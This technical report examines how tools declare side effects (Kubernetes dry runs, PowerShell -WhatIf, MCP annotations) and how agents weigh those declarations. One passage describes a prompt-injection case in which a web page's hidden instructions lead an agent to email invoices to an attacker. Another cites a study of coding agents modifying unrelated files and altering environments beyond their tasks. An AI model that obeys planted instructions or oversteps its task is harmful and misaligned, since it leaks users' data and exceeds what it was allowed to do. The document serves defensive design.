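2. The API server checks that the client has permission to make the change for real.
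3. It finds the webhooks that apply to the request. If one of them lacks a suitable declaration, the server doesn't call that webhook, and the request fails.
4. It calls the other webhooks and marks the request as a dry run, so that they know to suppress their side effects.
5. It validates the result and returns the object it would have stored, without storing it.

Most of the conventions in earlier sections leave the caller to guess when a developer declares nothing, but Kubernetes rejects the dry run. Older webhook configurations could also contain the values Some and Unknown, and the server rejects dry runs that involve either, according to the field's description in *validating webhook.rs*. When Kubernetes turned dry runs on by default in version 1.13, Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) told administrators that they might have to fix their webhooks first, and the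 failed requests gave them a reason to do so.

The field has since become compulsory, and Red Hat's *Webhook APIs* lists it among the four that every webhook must have. That closes the gap but may make the declarations less informative, because a developer who has to enter something can copy None from the first example in the documentation without considering whether it's true. Kubernetes guarantees that dry runs have no side effects, but the server can't check what a webhook does, so the guarantee depends on developers declaring side effects accurately.

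Kubernetes treats a request with a bare `?dryRun`, without `=All`, as a real request and carries it out. Some values in a dry run's response, including generated names, identifiers and network addresses, will differ in the real run. A dry run also needs the same permission as the real change, so a company can't use ordinary Kubernetes permissions to let an agent dry-run a deletion but not perform it. To do that, the company would need separate software that passes on only requests with `dryRun=All`.

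The `--dry-run` flag in the command-line program kubectl originally had no server version and only printed the object that kubectl would have sent. The server might have rejected that object, or a webhook might have changed it. Under the design document, `--dry-run=client` and `--dry-run=server` therefore replace the plain flag. An agent needs `--dry-run=server` to find out how the server would respond.

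### PowerShell's verbs, -WhatIf and -Confirm

PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language, has a more formal scheme than Unix. Its commands have names like Get-Item and Remove-Item, and Microsoft publishes a list of approved verbs with definitions. Get is for retrieving something, and Remove is for deleting it. PowerShell warns users who load a module whose commands use unapproved verbs, but it doesn't check whether a Get command only reads.

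Two flags have the same meaning wherever developers support them. With -WhatIf, a command describes what it would do without doing it, and with -Confirm it asks first. A developer might write a command for deleting an invoice like this:

```powershell
function Remove-Invoice {
    [CmdletBinding(SupportsShouldProcess, ConfirmImpact = 'High')]
    param($Id)
    if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess("invoice $Id", "Delete")) {
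        Invoke-RestMethod -Method Delete -Uri "https://billing.example/invoices/$Id"
    }
}
```

In PowerShell, declaring SupportsShouldProcess adds the -WhatIf and -Confirm flags to a command. The developer then has to call ShouldProcess before each change, such as a web request. Under -WhatIf, ShouldProcess prints a description and returns false, so the command skips the change.

The ConfirmImpact setting lets the developer rate how serious a command is, as None, Low, Medium or High. Users set a threshold with ConfirmPreference, and PowerShell prompts for confirmation if the command's rating is at least that high. The rating is Medium unless the developer changes it, and the threshold is normally High. Remove-Invoice would therefore prompt every time. Remove-Item, the usual command for deleting files, is rated Medium and normally deletes a file without prompting.

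The rating is one of the few commonly used declarations of how bad a change would be, which an agent can't learn from an HTTP method. But it is one developer's opinion on a four-level scale, and it doesn't distinguish permanent changes from expensive or embarrassing ones. An agent can also turn off the confirmation prompt by adding `-Confirm:$false`.

The preview can fail in several ways:

- If the developer adds SupportsShouldProcess but forgets to call ShouldProcess, Remove-Invoice accepts -WhatIf and deletes the invoice anyway. Invoke-RestMethod, which sends the request, has no -WhatIf of its own to stop it.
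- If the developer leaves out the CmdletBinding line and the check, the result is a simple function. PowerShell puts flags that a simple function doesn't recognise into a list of spare arguments, so it ignores -WhatIf and deletes the invoice.
- A function passes -WhatIf on to PowerShell's built-in commands automatically, but not to functions written in PowerShell in another module. A preview can therefore carry out part of the work for real.

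Microsoft's code checker, PSScriptAnalyzer, warns about the first mistake. It also warns if a function's name starts with one of eight verbs that suggest a change, such as New, Set or Remove, but the function lacks ShouldProcess. Send isn't one of the eight, so Send-Reminder would pass without a warning.

An agent that can read a function's code should check that ShouldProcess guards each change before trusting -WhatIf. If it can't read the code, it can run the command with -WhatIf on something disposable, such as a test invoice, and check that the invoice is still there.

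### Studies of agents at the command line

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how consistently programs use their flags, how often dry runs have side effects, or how often agents use dry runs. Several studies address closely related questions.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether coding agents stay within the limits of their tasks, and found that they tend to act before reading the relevant parts of a project. In the worst results, agents modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management runs and altered the working environment in 53% of system-task runs, for example by installing software or running `git checkout`. `git checkout` is another command whose name doesn't show what it will do, since it can switch to another version of a project or discard unsaved work, depending on its arguments. The same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks,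 which is some reason to build previews into the software around a model instead of relying on the model to request them.

Agents increasingly run without anyone approving their commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing live systems, observes that this leaves the agent's judgment as the only check before an irreversible side effect. A dry run would give the agent more information for that judgment, but only if it reads the output before continuing.

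Checking whether a flag exists is easier than working out what it does. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that inspects shell commands before they run, tested on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but rejected 10% of the valid ones. All of these false alarms came from the flag check, which relies on help texts that don't cover every flag. An agent that looks up a valid flag with `--help` may therefore find nothing about it.

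Manuals are also harder for models to use than they appear. *The Command Line GUIde* (2025) used a language model to turn manual pages into formal descriptions of valid commands. Simple prompting produced descriptions with too many errors to use, even though most of the commands were simple. The descriptions became usable when the model first wrote test commands and agents then repaired each description until the tests passed. *Caruca* (2025) also uses repeated prompts to extract a command's flags from its documentation. However, today's models are stronger, and explaining one flag is easier than describing a whole command.

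Neither a list of valid flags nor Althoubi's check would protect an agent that expects the wrong effect from a real flag, such as -n in git commit.

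## Read-only and destructive hints in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). MCP gives tools a common format for declaring side effects, with four optional fields, whereas command-line programs have no common format for declaring what a flag does.

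In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the software that calls them on the model's behalf. If the invoicing company ran an MCP server, a call would work as follows, according to *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name and input format, usually with a description. It may add *annotations*, which describe how the tool behaves.
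3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client may ask the user for confirmation. It then sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

The client can act on the annotations in step 4 even if it never shows them to the model. MCP's March 2025 revision introduced four annotations about side effects.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
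| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect on the environment | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. Each hint defaults to its most cautious value, so a client that follows the defaults must assume that an unlabelled tool might destroy something, even if the tool only looks up the time.

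As documented, "read-only" in MCP is stricter than "safe" in HTTP. A safe request may add a line to an access log, but Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for C# developers, specifies that read-only tools don't create, update or delete data "in any system". Read literally, this means a server that logs its calls couldn't label any tool read-only. Few developers will read it that literally, but a client can't tell which writes they chose to disregard.

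### Labels for the four invoice tools

The invoicing server might describe its reminder tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_reminder",
  "description": "Emails the customer a reminder about an unpaid invoice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"invoice_id": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["invoice_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
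    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The table gives the hints for all four tools, with a strict reading of "destructive".

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list_invoices | true | Not applicable | Not applicable | false |
| send_reminder | false | false | false | true |
| archive_invoice | false | true | true | false |
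| delete_invoice | false | true | true | false |

A developer can correctly label a send_reminder tool as non-destructive. In the Model Context Protocol schema, setting the destructive hint to false means that a tool "performs only additive updates", and a reminder only adds an email to the customer's mailbox. Nobody can recall that email, but the hint doesn't cover whether a change is reversible. Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office counts sending an email as destructive, so a model trained on their labels could easily misinterpret MCP's hint.

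Archiving an invoice has the opposite problem. The company can easily undo it, but a strict developer would label it destructive because it overwrites the invoice's status. A more lenient developer might label it non-destructive because no information is lost. With the strict labels, archiving and deleting look identical, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would interrupt the user before archiving an invoice but not before emailing a customer.

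A client can do better by combining hints. Of the four tools, only send_reminder is open-world, not read-only and not idempotent, so the client could also ask for confirmation before calling any tool with that combination. It would then ask before some harmless calls, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet that another company hosts.

The openWorldHint field also concerns what a tool may return, such as a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The Model Context Protocol project's post of March 2026 notes that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. A developer would probably label list_invoices as closed-world because it reads only the company's own records. But if customers can attach notes to their invoices, one could include instructions for the agent.

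The idempotentHint field has mattered more since July 2026, when the maintainers removed a way for clients to resume a broken reply. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses its connection during a call must now issue the call again as a new request with a new ID. Repeating the call is safe if the tool really is idempotent, but otherwise it may duplicate the side effect. The hint can't prevent this because it doesn't supply an idempotency key.

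### The dispute over untrusted hints

Anyone can write an MCP server and label its tools however they like. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

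As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the schema's comments, clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers, which is closer to Hosmer's view.

MCP's default for each hint is already the most cautious value, so a hint can only repeat the default or relax it. A client therefore gains nothing by believing an untrusted server only when its hints make a tool look more dangerous, even though a dishonest developer has little reason to exaggerate the danger. Such a client would treat every tool as if it had ignored the hints and applied the defaults, so its policy is the same as Hosmer's.

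Hosmer's rule is logically sound, but it would require the client to treat list_invoices on an untrusted server as potentially destructive and ask the user before every call. Such frequent prompts encourage the habit of automatic approval that OpenAI warns about.

A trusted server's hints can also be inaccurate. The invoicing company may fully trust its own server, but a converter may have derived the server's hints from HTTP methods, which can introduce errors.

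### What clients do with the hints

The specification doesn't define how a client should respond to each hint. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user the inputs before making the call. But it doesn't require a particular user interaction, so two compliant clients can treat the same tool differently.

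The Model Context Protocol project's post gives an example of a client response for each hint:

- **Read-only:** skip the confirmation prompt.
- **Destructive:** show a warning first.
- **Idempotent:** retry the call if it fails.
- **Open-world:** check the output for untrusted content.

Confirmation prompts are the most common use of the hints today, according to the post. For instance, when a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the client lists the files before the agent deletes any.

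Clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most trust any server the user has installed, so an unknown developer's server gets the same trust as the company's own, which is far from what Hosmer wanted. As of March 2026, no client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

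The post attributes part of this uneven use to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage the agent can do. Large companies want more annotations than MCP currently has.

The post doesn't identify which clients don't follow the defaults. A company can test its own client by connecting it to a server with three harmless tools that do the same thing. One would have no hints, one would have readOnlyHint set to true, and the third would have destructiveHint set to true. If the client calls the unlabelled tool without asking but stops at the one labelled destructive, it isn't following the defaults.

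### Hint or contract

According to the maintainers, a hint can't make a model resist malicious instructions or stop a tool from doing something the hint rules out. Each hint also describes only one tool, although the risk often depends on which tools an agent can combine.

The post's example of such a combination is Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Suppose an agent can list invoices, read web pages and send emails. A web page could contain hidden instructions to email the invoices to an attacker, and accurate hints on all three tools wouldn't by themselves stop the agent from following those instructions.

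A *policy engine*, software that applies a company's rules to each tool call, could use the hints to block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. For the invoicing service, this rule would block every reminder, because an agent has to read the invoices before it can decide which customers need one.

Developers keep proposing new annotations, so the maintainers drew up five questions for judging them:

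1. What would a client do differently because of the annotation?
2. Is the annotation useful without trust in the server?
3. Could developers use `_meta`, an existing field for private metadata, instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

The post explains the last question with the line "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." An annotation that is valuable only when it is true should be a contract, implemented in the login system, the network connection or the software that runs the tool. A good hint remains useful even if some servers get it wrong.

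Suppose the invoicing company proposed a `reversibleHint` to distinguish archiving from deleting. Clients could use it to skip the confirmation for reversible changes, which easily answers the first question. They would have to trust the hint. The company could try it out in `_meta` first, although other companies' clients wouldn't recognise it there. The last question is harder, because if the label were wrong and the client had skipped the confirmation, the company would lose an invoice for good. A mistake would do much less harm if the client only used the label to suggest archiving instead of deleting.

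The existing readOnlyHint has the same problem. A client can treat it as a hint when grouping tools in a menu, but a client that relies on it to skip confirmation needs it to be true, which by the maintainers' test calls for a contract. The test therefore works better for judging a particular use of an annotation than the annotation itself.

MCP supports contracts of this kind outside the annotations. The specification requires servers to have proper access controls and lets them return a different list of tools depending on the caller's permissions. The invoicing server could leave delete_invoice off the list for the agent's login and refuse any call to it, so the tool's label would no longer matter for that agent.

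### Proposals since March 2025

The hints haven't changed since March 2025. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, reworked much of how clients and servers communicate, but its changelog lists no changes to the tool annotations.

In April 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project set up an interest group to consider what annotations MCP should have, with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. The group can only make recommendations. The project's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four draft proposals for the group to discuss, including one for labelling sensitive data and one for "preflight checks". On 28 November 2026, the project's index listed none of the four as accepted or final.

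Preflight checks would address the problem that one label has to cover every possible use of a tool. For example, an accurate label for the browser_find tool in Waghmare and Sufi's registry would have to present every search as a possible write, because callers can name an output file. Under the proposal, the client would first send the planned inputs and receive hints for that particular call. This would allow an honest server to give precise hints, though hints could still be wrong or deliberately misleading.

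### What servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov's census shows how developers fill in the four fields. On 27 July 2026, the official MCP registry listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half could only run on a user's own machine, so the researchers left those out. They requested the list of tools from the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the rest failed to connect.

One publisher supplied 45.0% of the resulting 98,291 tools and filled in all four hints on every one, which skews the sample. The table therefore gives the results with and without that publisher.

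| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| A destructiveHint that applies, because the tool isn't read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The headline figure of 74.0% overstates how established the hints are, because nearly half of all tools outside the largest publisher have none. Trofimov and Novikov point out that even a field that a server fills in may carry no information, since destructiveHint means nothing on a read-only tool. Developers had set that field on 65.8% of all tools, but it applied to only 12.9%.

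About three quarters of the tools in that 12.9% set destructiveHint to false, meaning that they make changes but only by adding things. send_reminder would belong to this group. A client that relied on destructiveHint alone would let all of these tools through without a warning, including any that email customers.

The census also suggests why clients don't apply the defaults strictly. Excluding the largest publisher's tools, a strict client would have to treat at least 50.4% of tools as possibly destructive (the 47.2% without hints and the 3.2% labelled destructive). That is about sixteen times the share that developers labelled destructive. Many of the unlabelled tools probably only read data, but each would still trigger a warning.

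Servers that run on the user's own machine seem to have even fewer hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 such servers at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing any or supplying passwords. The 195 that worked had 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no annotations, compared with 41.5% of those in a hand-picked set of popular and reference servers.

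On every server in Afsar's sample that offered tools, either all the tools had annotations (72 servers) or none did (122). A hint is therefore probably missing because the developer never used annotations, not because of anything about the particular tool. An agent shouldn't conclude that an unlabelled list_invoices is more dangerous than a labelled one on another server, although it has less information about it.

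The census measured what servers declare about their tools, not how the tools behave, so its data cannot show whether the labels are accurate.

### Descriptions compared with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, looked at behaviour by reading the code of 2,214 servers written in Python. They extracted 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had both a description and code that they could compare. Most of the others had no description at all, possibly because their developers hadn't realised that MCP's Python software takes it from a comment in the code. The researchers then built a program, DCIChecker, which judges each tool in four steps:

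1. It collects everything the model would see, namely the tool's name, input format and description.
2. It collects the tool's code, including other functions in the project that the code calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately asks whether they are inconsistent.
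4. If the two answers differ, the model reviews both explanations and makes a final decision.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Among 400 tools that people had also checked, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent ones when asked to look for consistency. When asked to look for inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong. The combined procedure found 97%, and 4% of its reports were wrong.

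DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of those it could compare and 9.9% of all 19,200. At least one such tool appeared on 775 servers, or 35%, but 60% of the inconsistent tools were on the 183 servers that had three or more.

The true rate may be slightly higher. In the hand-checked set, eight of the 200 tools reported as inconsistent were consistent, and five of the 200 that had passed were inconsistent. If the same proportions hold for all 17,030 tools, about 1,830 of the reports are correct and the program missed about 380 other inconsistent tools, for a rate of roughly 13%. This correction is uncertain because the estimate of missed tools is based on only five cases.

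Most of these inconsistencies don't involve side effects. In 75.2% of them, the main fault was that the tool's function didn't match its description. The most common specific fault was that the description included features the code lacked. An agent that calls such a tool may fail at its task, but it usually won't change anything by accident.

Undeclared side effects were the main fault in the remaining 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools compared. This figure only approximates the rate of hidden writes, because it includes tools whose undeclared effect was to leak data or use excessive resources, and leaves out tools that hid a write but had a different main fault. For example, a tool that claimed to search for a file and deleted it instead would count as a mismatch of function.

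Four of the eight cases that Shi and colleagues describe in detail involve a write.

| What the description promises | What the code does | What the description hides |
|---|---|---|
| Runs database queries "safely" on salary records | Runs any SQL command and saves the changes | That the tool can alter or delete records |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | The missing approval, though not the order |
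| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions | An additional change |
| Sends a document to an outside service and returns its text | Also saves the results as files | A write by a tool that appears only to read |

The salary tool is the most dangerous of the four for an agent that needs to read data without changing it, because the word "safely" might lead the agent to test a command on real records. The document tool does less harm, although its files could gradually fill the disk. A developer who relied on its description, or a language model that drafted the hints from it, could easily make the honest mistake of labeling this tool read-only.

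Shi and colleagues judged tool descriptions, not hints, so their rates don't show how often readOnlyHint is wrong. The hints could be more accurate than the descriptions, since developers who add them may be more careful, or less accurate, since some publishers apply one template to thousands of tools. No published study seems to have measured this, although a program like DCIChecker could search the code of every tool labelled read-only for operations that write.

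## How much weight an agent should give a declaration

Nobody has measured how often MCP's read-only label is wrong, and the same goes for most of the older conventions. An agent still has to decide whether to call list_invoices. The argument for letting a declaration influence that decision has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent can't see the code that a call will run.
2. Most authors follow the convention, so operations declared read-only change things less often than other operations do.
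3. A read-only declaration should therefore lower the agent's estimate of the chance of a side effect, though not to zero.

The first premise is nearly always true of a service that somebody else runs. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with a tool described as a weather query. The tool returns the forecast, but it also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service, none of which an agent can learn from the description alone.

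The second premise requires more than a high share of true declarations, because a label is informative only if harmless operations have it more often than harmful ones. If a publisher's template labels every tool read-only and 90% of the tools are, then 90% of the labels are true, but the label is worthless as evidence because the tools that write have it too.

### Who notices when a GET request changes something

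For GET requests, the second premise is strongest on public pages, where crawlers and caches soon expose an undeclared write. Faulty pages behind a login can go unnoticed, as many did until Google Web Accelerator opened them in 2005. The premise is weakest for these pages, and agents often work behind logins.

Even public sites sometimes respond to a GET as they would to a POST. *When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) describes a program that visited 10,000 popular sites without logging in and recorded the POST requests that pages, forms and buttons sent. The program then moved the data from each request's body into the URL and sent the result as a GET. As a control, it also sent a GET without the data, to rule out pages that ignore their inputs. On 407 of the 3,200 sites where the program had recorded a POST (12.7%), the GET with the data produced a response equivalent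 to the POST's and the control did not.

This doesn't prove that any of those GET requests changed something, since many were probably searches. But Golinelli and colleagues also tested 115 requests that carried an anti-forgery token. For seven of them, on two sites, the server rejected a false token sent by POST but accepted it by GET. This is probably because many web frameworks check tokens only on methods that may change data, on the assumption that GET never does.

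An agent whose only web tool fetches pages could submit a form by accident. It might copy the form's fields into a URL to see what comes back, and on sites like these the server could treat that request as a submission.

So the second premise is probably true of most services, but it's less likely to be true of an old internal application than of a busy public one. The agent's starting estimate should reflect this.

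### Rates that answer a different question

Some published figures are easy to mistake for priors. In *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies*, Compagna, Jonker and colleagues found that around 14% of state-changing requests used GET. An agent estimating the chance that a GET request will change something needs a different figure, the share of GET requests that change state.

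To work out the chance that a GET operation writes from the share of writes that use GET, the agent has to know how common writes are. Suppose a service has 1,000 operations, 100 of which change something, and 14 of those 100 use GET. If 90% of the other 900 also use GET, that adds 810. The chance that a GET operation writes is then 14 in 824, or 1.7%. If half of the service's operations changed something and the two GET rates stayed the same, the chance would be 70 in 520, or 13%.

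*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired destructive MCP tools with the applications that might call them. In about 5.4% of the pairs, the tool was labelled non-destructive or read-only and its server didn't ask anyone to confirm. This figure has the same limitation, because the sample starts from destructive tools and so doesn't show how many tools with those labels are destructive. The study also counts sending a message as destructive, and some of the labels would be correct under MCP's narrower definition.

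*CRUDinfer* (Pasqua, Corradini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dey and colleagues in which the HTTP method didn't match the operation's real purpose in 8% of production API operations. That figure covers all HTTP methods, including mismatches between methods that all allow changes, so the share of GET operations that write could be far lower.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

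odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among operations that write than among those that don't. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 1% of GET operations change something, so the odds that a given one does are 1 to 99. The agent then sees "delete" in the operation's path, and that word is 50 times as common in the paths of GET operations that change something as in the paths of those that don't. The odds rise to 50 to 99, a probability of 50/149, or about 34%.

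The same result in whole numbers may be easier to believe. Of 10,000 GET operations, 100 write and 9,900 don't. The word "delete" appears in the paths of 50 of the operations that write (50%) and 99 of those that don't (1%). So when an agent sees "delete" in a path, the chance that the operation writes is 50 in 149, or about a third. The other 99 operations might show a confirmation page or list deleted invoices.

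Half of the operations that write have no warning word in their paths. Among the 9,851 operations without "delete", 50 still write, so the absence of the word only lowers the estimated chance of a write from 1% to 0.5%. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. On a well-run public service, where perhaps 0.1% of GET operations write, the word "delete" would raise the estimate to about 5%. On a neglected internal service that starts at 5%, it would raise the estimate to 72%.

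### Evidence that comes from one author

Suppose the operation also has the description "Deletes an invoice", and that this wording, taken alone, is also 50 times more likely among operations that write. If a program generated the description from the path, every operation with that path would have that description, whether or not it writes. The second likelihood ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at 34%. If the description were independent of the path, the second ratio would be 50, which gives odds of 2,500 to 99, or 96%.

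In general, the agent should multiply by

P(description | path, writes) / P(description | path, doesn't write)

where the vertical bar means "given". This ratio measures only what the description adds for someone who already knows the path. If a careful developer wrote the description separately, it could be well above 1.

Double counting does more harm when the evidence is reassuring. Suppose an MCP tool has a name beginning with "get", a description that mentions only retrieval, and a read-only hint, each ten times as common among read-only tools as among others. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 38% of tools aren't read-only, so an agent might start with a 38% estimate that this one isn't. If it counts all three signs separately, its estimate falls to 0.06%. If a converter derived all three from one GET method, they should count only once, and the right estimate is 5.8%, almost a hundred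 times higher.

Real declarations do seem to depend on each other in this way. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, the median server that uses hints had the same combination of hints on 79.4% of its tools. Some of those tools may really be alike, but a template would produce the same pattern. On servers with more than one misdescribed tool, Shi and colleagues found that 66% of the misdescribed tools had their server's most common type of fault. They suggest that shared habits and templates spread the same mistakes from tool to tool.

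An agent should therefore look for evidence from a source other than the declaration's. One example is the permission a server requires for an operation, which may be set by whoever manages access rather than whoever wrote the description. Testing the operation is better still. Pasqua and colleagues' program, CRUDinfer, guesses what an operation does from its HTTP method, then calls the operation to check. To confirm that an operation creates records, the program runs it and then looks for a new record with a read operation it has already confirmed. If the test fails, the program tries other guesses. On a set of benchmark APIs, more than 95% of its conclusions were correct.

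These tests need disposable data. Pasqua and colleagues describe deletion by GET as a common bad practice, and they point out that a testing tool would call such an operation repeatedly and delete the records that its other tests need.

### Why it matters where the faults are

Faulty operations tend to occur in the same API. Sahin and Arcuri (2026), in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*, ran automatic tests on 36 open-source APIs. One test sends the same PUT request twice and compares what the service returns after each. In an average run, it found 4.6 PUT operations that weren't idempotent, all in a single API. One of these added a new entry to a list of assignments every time. The test could have missed others because it compares only numbers, true-or-false values and the lengths of lists. None of the study's nine tests checks for GET requests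 that write, although Sahin and Arcuri mention coming across some that create records.

The risk of a long task changes when undeclared writes are concentrated in certain services. Suppose 12% of services have undeclared writes, a figure borrowed from the old survey of 45 interfaces, and that 4% of GET operations in those services write, an invented figure. An average GET operation then has a 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.48% chance of writing. The table compares two agents that each make 200 calls.

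| | 200 different services, one call each | 200 different operations in one service |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 − (1 − 0.0048)²⁰⁰ | 0.12 × (1 − 0.96²⁰⁰) |
| Chance of at least one undeclared write | About 62% | About 12% |
| Average number of undeclared writes | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The averages are the same, but the second agent usually makes no undeclared writes, and when it does, it makes about eight. A company that used only the average would misjudge both agents. The first will probably change something by accident, while the second probably won't but may damage several records in one system before anyone notices.

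Grouping also lets an agent learn more from each undeclared write it finds. After finding one in a service, the agent knows that the service is among the faulty 12%, so its estimate for that service's next untried GET operation should rise from 0.48% to 4%. In practice it should rise further, because faulty services differ. If half of them had a rate of 1% and half a rate of 7%, the average would still be 4%, but the first undeclared write the agent found would more likely come from the worse half, and the new estimate would be about 6%.

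The agent should also take clean results into account. After 50 different GET operations that changed nothing, the chance that the service is faulty falls from 12% to 1.7%, and the estimated chance that the next operation changes something falls to 0.07%. But the agent can count an operation as clean only if somebody compared the records before and after, because a response can look normal even when the operation changed something.

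### When to check first

Whether a 2% risk is acceptable depends on what could go wrong. Let p be the probability that a call has an unwanted side effect, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of checking first, for example by asking a colleague. The agent should go ahead without checking if

p × L < C

Suppose the invoicing service has two unfamiliar GET operations, and the agent estimates a 2% chance that each makes an undeclared write. One exports a list of invoices and might also mark them as exported, which would take €10 of someone's time to reset. The other shows a customer's settlement offer and might also accept it, which would cost the company €3,000. Asking a colleague costs €1.

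| Operation | p | L | p × L | Decision at C = €1 | Highest p at which the agent needn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the invoices | 2% | €10 | €0.20 | Go ahead | 10% |
| Show the settlement offer | 2% | €3,000 | €60 | Ask first | 0.03% |

To go ahead with the second operation, the agent would need evidence that is about 60 times more likely to appear if the operation is harmless than if it is harmful. A read-only hint that a converter copied from the GET method isn't such evidence, because it doesn't change the 2%.

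The rule assumes that checking removes the risk. If the colleague would catch only half of the bad calls, the agent should compare C with half of p × L. If the colleague approves everything by habit, asking wastes money. The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing €3,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of €60. A small firm that couldn't survive a particular loss should use a higher figure for L than the amount in the accounts.

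Checking becomes a real burden when an agent does it all day. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to records of 1,209 ordinary runs and found that the agents would have asked a person 1,904 questions, or 1.57 per run. At €1 per question, the policy would save money only if it prevented an average loss of more than €1.57 per run. A simpler policy based on whether each call reads or writes would have led to almost as many questions, 1,895.

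The agent can also reduce L instead of p, for instance by saving a copy of a file before editing it. Waghmare and Sufi's system allows a lower risk class for such a call only after a check confirms that the copy exists. The copy protects only that file, so it doesn't reduce the loss from a payment or a disclosure.

Declarations are much less informative about L than about p. To see how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi translated MCP's hints into their own five classes of recoverability. The result differed from their draft label for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of these it changed whether the agent would ask. Switching from the labels to the hints would make the agent stop asking about 20 tools and start asking about 41. These aren't error rates, because nobody knows which source was right. For a tool without a usable label or hint, their system assumes the most serious class, which in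 terms of the rule means assuming a large L until there is a reason not to.

### The conventions side by side

The error rates in the last column of the table can't be used to rank the conventions, because they come from different kinds of samples. Some are calculated over services and others over operations, and the MCP hints figure is calculated over destructive tools rather than labels.

| Convention | What it declares | What it omits | Who checks it | Best measured error rate |
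|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET and other safe methods | The caller requests no change | Incidental effects, disclosure of data | Nobody, though crawlers expose faults on public pages | 12% of APIs with updates used GET for them (2013–14) |
| QUERY | The same, for searches with a request body | The same as GET | Nobody | Not measured |
| PUT and DELETE | A repeat has no further intended effect | How serious the effect is, whether anyone can undo it | Nobody | For PUT, faults in 1 of 36 APIs (Sahin and Arcuri) |
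| Idempotency keys | The server acts at most once per key | Whether anyone can undo the action | The server, until the key expires | Not measured |
| OpenAPI descriptions | Method, inputs, responses, permissions | Any standard field for side effects | The server checks permissions, nobody checks the rest | Not measured |
| Smithy and Protocol Buffers labels | Whether an operation is read-only or idempotent | Whether anyone can undo it | Nobody compares them with the code's behaviour | Not measured |
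| "Get" names in program code | By custom, that the method only returns a value | Everything else | Nobody | About 2% did undocumented extra work, some of it harmless |
| GraphQL queries, OData functions | No side effects | Whether anyone can undo the writes in other operations | Nobody checks the code behind them | Not measured |
| PostgreSQL function labels | Whether a function may modify the database | Effects outside the database | The database, in part | Not measured |
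| Effect types | The most that a function may do | How often it does it, usually whether anyone can undo it | The compiler, except for escape hatches and foreign code | Not measured |
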